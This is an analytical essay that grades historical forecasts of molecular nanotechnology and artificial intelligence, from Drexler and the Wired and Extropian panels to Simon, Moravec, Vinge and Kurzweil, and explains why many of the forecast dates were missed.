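Compute!'s *Editor's Notes* (1987) reported that Drexler expected the breakthrough in 20 years, "give or take a decade or two", from advances in molecular engineering and artificial intelligence. That range runs from 1987 to 2027, so it has not quite ended. In 1994, according to the Foresight Institute, Drexler gave "conservative" planning figures of 20 years for someone counting on the benefits of nanotechnology and 10 years for someone worried about a rival getting it first. These were safety margins more than forecasts, so they could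 reasonably differ.

Drexler gave his clearest early date in a 1993 statement to the magazine Wired, now in Elon University's collection of old predictions. He said that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", with devices the size of molecules and a million 1993 supercomputers fitting in a pocket. By 2015 some chip features were only a few nanometres across, but a good phone could match only one or perhaps a few of the fastest computers of 1993, so his prediction about computing power was too high by a factor of several hundred thousand. Chips really were shrinking, but the trend could not continue down to molecular devices without a new way of making them.

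Drexler expected the effects of technologies on one another to bring the assembler sooner. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk he gave the year before the book, Drexler (1985) expected American and Japanese programmes in advanced computing, along with automated design and robotics, to shorten the wait. Foresight's summary of the book makes the same argument more generally, saying that several technologies were speeding up at once, so anyone who studied one trend alone would probably be misled. Computing is a common driver in this argument, and it did become vastly cheaper, but it helps most with designing parts rather than making them.

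### Wired's panel of five

In 1995 Wired asked five researchers when various products of nanotechnology would arrive. They were Drexler, the chemists Robert Birge and Richard Smalley, the materials scientist Donald Brenner, and the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who ran an online discussion group on nanotechnology.

| Panellist | Molecular assembler | Nanocomputer | Cell repair | Dates missed by December 2026 |
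|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birge | 2005 | 2040 | 2030 | 1 |
| Brenner | 2025 | 2040 | 2035 | 1 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 3 |
| Hall | 2010 | 2010 | 2050 | 2 |
| Smalley | 2000 | 2100 | 2010 | 2 |
| Average | 2011 | 2041 | 2029 | |

Nobody has built an assembler, so all five forecasts of one have failed. Four of the other ten forecast dates have also passed without the machine Drexler described. The remaining six forecasts are still open, and they look better mainly because their dates are later.

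In 1995 Smalley gave the earliest date for the assembler, yet within a few years he was its most famous critic. He may have had something simpler in mind when he answered, since a one-line question leaves a lot of room for interpretation. He also expected cell repair 90 years before nanocomputers, which suggests the same thing, because Drexler's repair machines were to have computers on board.

The gaps between the dates are more informative than the dates. Drexler allowed three years between the first assembler and the repair of human cells, while Birge allowed 25 and Hall 40. Even with a working assembler, someone would have to design the repair machine, learn what a healthy cell looks like in atomic detail, and test the machine on patients. Three years is plausible only if the assembler and automated design software do nearly all of this work.

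A lenient grader could give these forecasts some credit for results achieved by other methods. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby for a rare genetic disease with a gene-editing drug designed to correct the child's own mutation in the liver. This was a kind of cell repair, but it used bacterial enzymes and packets of fat rather than an assembler. It came seven years after Drexler's date and five years before Birge's. The treatment might fulfil a general forecast of "repair of faults inside living cells", but not Drexler's forecast of repair machines.

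### Seven futurists, and Yudkowsky

In 1995 Drexler also took part in a larger forecasting exercise among the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists. He, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others estimated when a range of advances would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced a retrospective that graded the answers and ranked Drexler last. He had expected that by 2026 complete assemblers would exist, doctors would be able to revive people frozen at death, and people would have copied human minds into computers.

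None of this has happened. The comparison is fairer than most, because all seven people answered the same questions. But the three failures are closely connected, since Drexler was relying on molecular machines to repair frozen bodies and probably to scan brains. Much of his low grade may come from a single mistake about the assembler. One defence of Drexler is that he would be wrong only by a factor of two if all of this arrived in the next 30 years. By the waiting-time arithmetic, a forecast that needs several advances can easily be that late. However, someone could have offered the same defence in 2015, and the delay that a factor of two allows grows every year.

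Others in the same circles made bolder forecasts. Yudkowsky, who later named the multiple-stage fallacy, was about 20 when he wrote *Major Technologies* in January 1999. He expected "a major storm" within 15 years unless there was a sudden breakthrough in AI, but this forecast is too vague to score. He was much clearer in another early essay, which the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky noted that Drexler's rough figure for nanotechnology had been 2015, suspected that progress had since sped up, and guessed "no later than 2010".

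Yudkowsky's evidence was that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence, and from it any protein, and that microscopes could put single atoms where the operator wanted them. Both claims were broadly true and showed that two of the required advances were well under way, but he reasoned as if the rest would soon follow. Garfinkel thought this record was a reason to defer less to Yudkowsky's views on the risks of AI. Yudkowsky has since disowned what he wrote before 2002, and one early guess is weak evidence of anyone's judgment two decades later. The guess is still a good example of judging a convergence forecast by its most advanced parts.

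*Nanotechnology*, a post to the Extropians' mailing list in November 1996, derived its date more simply, from the growth of computing power. It estimated that computers of the time performed 10¹² operations a second and the brain 10¹⁷. If computing power doubled every 18 months, computers would match the brain in 25 years. Machines would then do the research, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and computing power would become infinite after three more years. The post rounded the result to 2025. It treated everything else, including molecular machines, as a consequence of this one trend.

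### Which parts arrived

The first step in Drexler's plan was designing proteins, which researchers can now do. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this line of work. Drexler was right about the direction, and he was right that computing would help, since much of the recent progress came from AI. But most of the progress came well after the dates he gave.

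DNA proved to be another good building material. The chemist Nadrian Seeman built a cube from it in 1991, and Foresight gave him a prize for such structures in 1995. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand into almost any flat shape, and other groups soon extended the method to three-dimensional ones. Drexler's 1981 plan had relied on proteins, so DNA offered a new route to its early stages.

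Microscopes that can move atoms arrived first. In 1989 two IBM physicists spelled out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms on very cold metal. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* notes that this had no practical use at the time. In 2003 a Japanese team carried out the simplest form of mechanosynthesis, using only mechanical force from a microscope's tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and press another back in.

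| Required advance | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Atomically precise tools | Microscopes can place single atoms, slowly and mostly on cold, flat surfaces |
| Reactions that can be steered | Works for a few reactions; nobody has a full set for building solid objects |
| Design software | Very good for proteins and DNA; largely untested for rigid machines |
| Error control | Partial methods for DNA and proteins; nothing comparable for mechanical assembly |
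| Path from first tool to factory | Nobody has built a molecular tool that can make a better one |

Chemists have made molecular machines of other kinds. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moved along a track, picked up three amino acids and joined them in order. It took hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds several every second. Foresight set a harder test in 1996, when it offered $250,000 to the first team to build both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. Nobody had claimed the prize twenty years later.

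Designs for the final products are plentiful. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Archives* notes that Freitas has designed many medical robots "decades in advance" of anyone's ability to build them. Merkle told MIT Technology Review in 1999 that computer scientists were comfortable with assemblers because "You can do it on a computer." Even a detailed design doesn't show how close a machine is to being built if nobody can test it.

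### Smalley's objection and Drexler's replies

Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that assemblers would never work. He reasoned that a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the site as well as the one being added, and that an assembler would need more fingers to control them all than the space could hold. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were meant to release.

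Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. The tool would hold one reactive molecule, which would react by ordinary chemistry once in position. Ribosomes already build large molecules to order without gripping every atom. When the two debated in a chemistry magazine in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but replied that enzymes need water and cannot build in steel or silicon. Drexler answered that he was proposing mechanical positioning in a vacuum, without enzymes, which Smalley saw as giving up the only example known to work.

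The 2003 experiment with silicon atoms counts against the broadest version of Smalley's claim, since force alone made and broke chosen bonds. It does not show that the method can be general, fast and reliable. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* says of Smalley that "Nobody knows whether he was right", which is fair if the question is whether assemblers are possible. But the forecasts were about when assemblers would arrive, and to judge those it is enough to know that the chemistry was harder than the forecasters allowed for.

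The British physicist Richard Jones made a subtler case in *Soft Machines* (2004) and a list of challenges he published the next year. Living cells work in warm water, where molecules constantly shake and stick together. Their machinery is soft because it uses both effects, which would hinder rigid gears. The surfaces of very small crystals also tend to rearrange themselves, so a part may not keep its designed shape. Reactive tools would also need a clean vacuum that let in raw materials but kept out stray molecules. Jones thought supporters of assemblers had seriously underestimated the work needed to build them, but he did not claim to have proved them impossible.

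Some of these problems have theoretical solutions. For example, a molecular ratchet sometimes slips backwards because of heat, but the chance of a slip falls exponentially as the driving energy increases. At 20 times the typical thermal energy, it is about e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion. Extreme cold reduces the shaking, and better pumps remove more gas. But people who work with these microscopes report that small clumps of atoms can settle into several arrangements even near absolute zero, and that a tip meant to pick up one atom may pick up a cluster. It is hard for people working on such a project to tell whether these are ordinary engineering problems or signs that the design is wrong.

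MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a speech in which Drexler said "there is no controversy" and that nobody had given him a technical criticism that stood up. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told the magazine that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as researchers learned more about making things at the nanoscale. Times Higher Education's *Drexler*, a review of a book about him, mocks the habit of treating each chemical difficulty as something chemists could be told to remove.

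In 2006 a panel of the US National Academies assessed molecular manufacturing for Congress. The encyclopaedia article *K. Eric Drexler* quotes the panel's view that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency such manufacturing might reach, or the best research path towards it. The panel recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. If the panel was right, there was very little basis for the precise dates forecast in 1995.

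### Money

Hall, who had forecast the assembler for 2010, later argued in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) that the science never got a proper trial. He blamed established researchers. In his account, when the US government began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, they had a strong incentive to call their existing work nanotechnology, take the money and keep Drexler's ideas out. The word's meaning certainly changed. Edge complains that it came to refer to little more than the chemistry of small particles, in products such as sunscreen and ski wax. The US government has since spent tens of billions of dollars on work under that name, almost none of it on assemblers.

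Other supporters blame the incentives for the missed dates. Investors dislike waiting 10 or 20 years, and whoever built the first assembler might not profit much, because buyers would use it to build better ones. On this view, only a government effort like the wartime Manhattan Project could have met Drexler's dates, and the United States had lost the ability to run such a project by the 1970s.

Lack of money must have slowed the work, but some facts fit this explanation badly. In his November 1998 speech, Drexler joked that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he had not applied for any. Private backers existed, and the Texas company Zyvex set out in 1997 to build an assembler. Its successor now sells equipment that removes single hydrogen atoms from silicon, mostly to people making experimental quantum devices. In 2008 Philip Moriarty, an Irish physicist at the University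 of Nottingham, won about £1.7 million of public money to test some of Freitas and Merkle's proposed reactions on diamond. His group used force to flip pairs of atoms on silicon, but five years of work did not produce the diamond-building reactions. The grant was small next to a national programme, so this result does not refute Hall, but it does suggest that the early steps were hard even for skilled people with the money to try them. No other country built an assembler either, though several had the means and would have gained a great deal.

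### Parts with no use of their own

An assembler required many advances, which helps to explain why money went to those that were useful on their own. Protein design leads to drugs and vaccines, DNA structures are useful in laboratory research, and atom-moving microscopes help physicists study surfaces. Each attracted funds and talented people without any promise of an assembler, and each made steady progress. A molecular bearing, or a tool for adding carbon to diamond, has little value until most of the assembler's other parts exist. Licklider had noticed the same problem with programming languages for real-time work, which hardly anyone developed before there were machines to run them.

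The shortage of money was partly a result of needing many advances at once, so the two shouldn't be treated as separate explanations and compared. Difficult physics made the shortage worse by lengthening the wait before any part could pay for itself. The physics seems the most important of these causes. If building in diamond had been easy, a few million pounds would probably have produced something striking, and more money would have followed. But this is a judgment about one technology that nobody has built, and the history can't show what would have happened with a hundred times the funding.

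Having several possible routes to an assembler raises the chance of building one only slightly, because the routes differ only in how they reach a first tool. There are at least three, which start from proteins, DNA and microscopes, and in *Radical Abundance* (2013) Drexler himself put more weight on the soft, biological ones. When critics cite the long list of required advances, his supporters can fairly reply that a critic would have to rule out every route. That reply works well for the first tool, but after that all three routes need stiffer materials, a wide range of reactions, error control and a way to multiply the machinery.

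Having several technical routes raises the chance of getting the benefits expected from an assembler much more than the chance of building one. Drexler wanted assemblers to cure diseases and make goods cheaply, and gene editing and better factories already do some of that. Each success by another route also gives people less reason to pay for an assembler.

### The 2002 report on converging technologies

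While chemists argued about assemblers, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002) forecast convergence itself. Its editors were two officials at the US National Science Foundation: Mihail Roco, an engineer who helped to found the national nanotechnology programme, and William Bainbridge, a sociologist. The report, which grew out of a December 2001 workshop, argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and the study of the mind would merge because researchers in all four fields were learning to work with matter at the same tiny scale. It listed 20 benefits that the merger could bring within 10 to 20 years.

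In the table below, "yes" means people in rich countries could ordinarily use or see everything important in the item by the end of 2022. "Partly" means a substantial part had arrived by then, and "vague" means there is no fair way to test the item. These marks are rough judgments, and another reader would change several of them.

| Vision, shortened | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast links between brains and machines transform work, driving and war | No | Implants were still in small trials |
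| 2. Wearable sensors and computers inform people about health, pollution and surroundings | Partly | Watches and phones did much of this, but few detected pollutants |
| 3. Robots and software agents become far more useful by fitting human goals | Partly | Voice assistants were common but limited |
| 4. People of all abilities learn faster and more reliably | No | No sign of a general improvement |
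| 5. Teams cooperate across distance, language and profession | Yes | Video calls, shared documents and machine translation |
| 6. Bodies become healthier, easier to repair and more resistant to ageing | Partly | New vaccines and treatments, but none known to slow human ageing |
| 7. Machines and buildings use adaptive materials with exactly the desired properties | No | Builders still relied on steel, concrete and ordinary composites |
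| 8. Technology offsets many disabilities and eradicates some | Partly | Better implants and artificial limbs, but no disability eradicated |
| 9. Drones, smart materials and invulnerable networks strengthen defence | Partly | Drones arrived, but hackers still broke into networks |
| 10. Anyone, anywhere, gets needed information at once, suited to them | Yes | Smartphones and search engines, though about a third of the world was offline |
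| 11. Designers gain new tools and a better understanding of creativity | Partly | Many new tools, little new understanding |
| 12. Control of genetics brings great benefits and ethical consensus | Partly | Gene editing arrived and consensus did not |
| 13. Cheap launches, robot-built bases and mining open up space | Partly | Reusable rockets, but no bases or mines |
| 14. New forms of organisation make administrators vastly more effective | Vague | No agreed measure |
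| 15. People understand the forces shaping their lives far better | Vague | No agreed measure |
| 16. Intelligent factories combine mass production with custom design | Partly | More robots and sensors, but custom goods stayed unusual |
| 17. Cheap sensors greatly raise farm yields and cut waste | Partly | Large farms used them, without a dramatic rise in yields |
| 18. Transport becomes safe, cheap and fast | Partly | Live traffic data and electric cars, but over a million road deaths a year |
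| 19. Sciences borrow one another's methods, such as genetics using language processing | Yes | Researchers used language-model techniques to study proteins |
| 20. One unified curriculum, from atoms to the cosmos, transforms education | No | Schools kept separate subjects |

Leaving out the two vague items, 3 of the remaining 18 came true in full (17%), and 14 came true at least in part (78%). Counting each "partly" as half a point gives a score of 47%. As of December 2026, AI agents have moved item 3 to a "yes", which raises the score to 50%. Eleven items were rated "partly" because the report combined several predictions in each one, so requiring every part to come true is a much harder test than giving credit for any part.

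Eight of the items depend mainly on information technology (2, 3, 5, 10, 11, 16, 17 and 19), and these scored 69% at the 2022 deadline. Another eight depend more on bodies, materials or vehicles (1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 13 and 18) and scored 38%. Both education items failed. Dividing the items after seeing the results could easily exaggerate the gap, but the gaps in Albright's review and in Kott and Perconti's are in the same direction.

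The report's central idea was that work at the nanoscale would bring the fields together, but in the items that came true, the connection was mostly software. Even item 19, the most far-sighted on the list, came about because protein sequences can be written as strings of letters. Researchers could give these strings to programs designed for human language and test the idea within days. The brain implants in item 1 also draw on several of the four fields, but their makers have to test each new version by operating on a few patients at a time.

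## Forecasts of artificial intelligence before 2000

Artificial intelligence is a more informative case than the molecular assembler, which nobody has built. Computers now have several of the abilities that researchers promised in the 1950s, so the history of the field can show what supplied the missing parts. Many of the forecasters also gave their reasons, which show what they thought was still missing.

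### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote a speech that Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 | 30 |
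| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 on a lenient reading, November 2026 at the latest | 29 to 59 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Hard to date; arguably the 1990s | About 30 |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | Has not happened | 59 so far |

The lenient date for the theorem is 1996, when a program called EQP ran for five weeks and proved a conjecture in algebra that had been unsolved for sixty years. Few people outside the subject would call that result important. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is widely considered important. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the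 AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it.

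A strict grader could object that Riemann supplied the statement and that Alpöge guided the approach, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But AI had already proved less famous theorems by then, so 2026 is the latest reasonable date for this prediction coming true, and an earlier date is probably better.

Simon and Newell made these predictions because they thought the main idea was already in hand. Computers could already solve exactly stated problems that had a known method. In the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they expected programs to solve other problems as people do, using heuristics, or rules of thumb that guide a search. They admitted that working examples were "still very few". One program proved theorems in logic, another told the letter O from the letter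 A, and others played checkers or rudimentary chess.

The chess prediction depended mostly on one measurable trend, the growth of computer speed, but it was still 30 years too early because nobody knew how much speed was needed. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, computer chess went from beginner to champion through a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. That increase is about 23 doublings. To fit them into ten years, computers would have had to double in speed every five months, but they were doubling about every two years. At that rate they would have reached champion level in about 2003, but special chips brought the date forward.

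Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) answers the mathematician Richard Bellman, who thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Simon never recanted. In a 1998 e-mail, preserved in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. His assessment is defensible if only the direction of the predictions matters, but he had given a date for each of the four.

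### One theory for everything

Many early researchers believed that the principles behind great chess would also explain other kinds of thinking, according to a 1983 history of the field quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016). They assumed that a theory of problem solving would also drive progress in perception, language and common sense.

Deep Blue won by examining 200 million positions a second, and its designers did not try to copy human strategy. The chess forecast therefore came true without the theory that was supposed to make the other forecasts come true.

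Simon's broader and best-known prediction was that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People usually date it to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, since Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. That reading seems too charitable, because Simon made no exceptions in his sentence about capability. The advantage he described was comparative, and people would keep it in some jobs even if machines were better at all of them.

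The prediction has still not come true, most clearly for physical work, where robots remain far less capable than people. Simon was roughly right about which jobs would take longest to automate.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but none had by the time he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which most people would take to mean by the 1990s.

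Marvin Minsky probably never made the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". He denied it at once and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article. It gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald" and described a robot as fit to explore the Moon for months, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. The quotation shouldn't count when scoring Minsky's forecasts.

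In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed starting with a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. He expected a machine with the potential of a human baby to cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than that. He guessed that the whole sequence would be complete in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. His mistake was to treat the step from lizard to baby as a matter of expense, requiring no new discovery.

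### What the early researchers could not see

The British AI researcher Donald Michie had a good explanation for why so many advances stayed hidden. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), he pointed out that a chess amateur can see that grandmaster chess is deep, but there are no amateurs at walking about or picking things up. These skills feel simple because everyone has practised them since infancy and has forgotten learning them. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist and back was much harder for a machine than a flight to the Moon. The Apollo computer worked in a world that a few equations described completely, whereas on the way to the shop the door might be locked or the stairs blocked.

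Language posed a similar hidden problem. Michie borrowed an example from Terry Winograd, who had written a program that discussed toy blocks in English. In one sentence, councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate because "they" fear violence; in another, because "they" advocate revolution. A reader knows at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first and the women in the second, but only from knowing how councils and protesters behave. People who forecast machine translation in the 1950s were therefore also assuming that computers would gain common sense, usually without noticing.

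Some researchers saw that ideas were missing, and they were more cautious about dates. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer, in which components worked together in groups and no single one had a job that could be described. That description fits the neural networks behind today's AI fairly well. Shannon expected that designing such a computer would take "very penetrating insights". He gave no date specific enough to check, but he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. By 1977 John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, would say only that it would take between five and 500 years, and that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project".

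Michie listed seven abilities that a working model of an intelligent system needed: representing its surroundings, making plans, looking where it needed to, recovering from errors, coping with messy environments, accepting new goals, and generalising from experience. Each already existed in some experimental program. He thought a primitive system with all seven was "not very far off", but he considered the last ability the least understood.

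A 1972 poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when they expected human-level AI, but not how confident they were. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. When Grace reviewed these forecasts in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), nearly three quarters had not yet proved wrong. The 50-year limit passed in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which few people would have called the equal of an adult. The 42% who expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years were therefore right, and many of those who expected it in 20 to 50 years may turn out to have been only modestly early.

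The poll makes the famous forecasts look unrepresentative. Simon, Minsky and Good wrote theirs down, and the sceptics mostly did not bother.

### Moravec's brain estimate

In 1950 Turing tried to forecast artificial intelligence from hardware. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a billion bits of memory would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had about that much memory, but no program could fool questioners that often.

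Moravec made a much more detailed attempt. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that matching a brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second, which a $10 million supercomputer would reach by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he raised the requirement tenfold and explained how he got the new figure.

He started with the retina, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

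1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much work for its size, matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

Moravec also cited Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for his estimate, because Moravec could not independently measure that fraction and could have found almost any value plausible.

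The step from retina to brain is the least certain. A later version of the estimate, in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, makes the brain 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's circuitry, a change that hardly matters. But in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), an exchange between Moravec and several critics, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons. Counting neurons therefore gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure too large, yet Sandberg concluded that it might be too small. His other method, counting signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, gave 10 billion MIPS.

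These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000, but with exponential growth, a large error in the requirement causes only a modest error in the date. The table starts from the 500 MIPS that Moravec thought a typical AI program had in 1998.

| Requirement | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million MIPS | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
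| 10 billion MIPS | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

Moravec forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. In 2009, they ran at about 10,000 MIPS. Grace (2015) notes that by then Moravec thought closing the gap would take another 20 to 30 years, apparently because costs were no longer falling as fast.

His original date has proved more accurate than the revised one. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card that does about 100 trillion simple calculations a second and sold it for about $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. An ordinary processor is still far slower, and the card reaches that speed only by doing the same operation on many numbers at once. But neural networks consist mostly of such operations, so it seems fair to count the hardware forecast as correct.

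### What the estimate left out

According to a 1988 forecast, a supercomputer that could do 10 trillion calculations a second would be available in 2010 for about $10 million. Virginia Tech built one in 2003 for about $5 million. The hardware was not enough to produce artificial intelligence, because nobody knew how to make the machine think.

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI, had raised this problem in 1998. Moravec's best examples of progress keeping pace with computing were chess, vision and speech. Many researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computers were too slow. They worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and Hanson saw no reason why faster chips would supply it. Another critic, Włodzisław Duch, said that speed was necessary but that the right structure was too.

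Moravec answered that AI researchers had barely tested the effect of faster computers. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers moved to cheaper machines as their budgets shrank, and their programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. He thought Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only conscious thought, when most of what people know is unconscious.

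Hanson asked Moravec why, if computing power sets the pace of AI research, one shouldn't dismiss most researchers and buy better computers for the rest. Moravec supposed that 1,000 researchers have ordinary machines that double in power each year, and that full AI arrives in year 20. Keeping 125 researchers and spending the savings on their computers would bring the hardware forward to year 17, and keeping ten would bring it to year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model therefore needed to include how many trials AI would take and what each one cost. Otherwise, it might imply that the best plan was to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

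Moravec's forecast required both computing power and a large number of discoveries, but he gave a date only for the computing power. He thought the discoveries would follow because evolution had found intelligence by blind trial and error in small useful steps, and engineers with faster machines could experiment faster.

By late 2026 he looks more right than Hanson about knowledge. Language models get theirs by learning from vast amounts of text, and more computing power lets them learn more. But this also required two things the estimate did not include: the internet, which supplied the text, and new network designs such as the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

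Moravec did foresee that large computers "at the factory" would do the learning and that companies would copy the results into smaller machines. He suggested factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the brain-sized ones. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would have occupied one of these factory computers for more than six years. Underestimating training made his forecast too early. He also erred in the opposite direction by assuming that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were so cheap. Companies now spend billions of dollars on such machines because one trained model can work for millions of customers at once.

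Moravec was least accurate about the order of events. He pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing as a rising flood. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks, which he expected to be submerged by about 2048. Computers passed the best chess players long ago and have helped to prove theorems. But they learned to hold a conversation long before they could tidy a kitchen, and the research was not funded by mass-market robots, as Moravec had expected.

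This history makes it harder to say how many advances AI still needed in 1957. Someone who counted vision, speech, translation, planning and common sense as separate inventions would have had good reason for pessimism. Neural networks that learn from examples eventually supplied most of them, once computers were fast enough and there was enough data. The ability Michie considered least understood turned out to provide many of the others. Early researchers were right that a few general ideas could achieve a great deal, but they had the wrong ideas, and the ones that worked needed far more computing power than they had.

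### Vinge and Kurzweil

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar forecast with fewer calculations. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave four routes: a single computer, a large network, a close link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. His forecast needed only one route to succeed, and because three of them depended on better hardware, progress in hardware would help all three.

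Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Whether they had the means by 2023 is arguable, since AI already outperformed every human at some tasks but no machine did so at every task. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, a date that has not yet passed.

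Kurzweil made the most precise forecast of this kind in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated the brain's speed at 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He forecast that a $4,000 computer would reach this speed by 2019, but none did. He expected engineers to develop the software by copying methods from detailed scans of the brain.

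Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and this forecast has done much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. When the model had instructions to play a character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil meant a longer and harder test, so the forecast isn't settled, and it has three years left. The ability arrived without the cheap hardware or brain scans he had thought it needed, and he was close on the date partly because his errors offset one another.

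Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil made much more accurate forecasts than Simon and Minsky. This is some evidence that the driver the first three all identified was real, but they also wrote 30 or 40 years later, and any guess of "about thirty years" made in the 1990s would now look accurate, whatever the reasoning behind it.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of these dates, 34 (36%) fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast. Expert predictions often differed by fifty years and looked much like those of non-experts, and like the 15 predictions that had already failed. Only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their own expected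 death, which is poor support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their lives.

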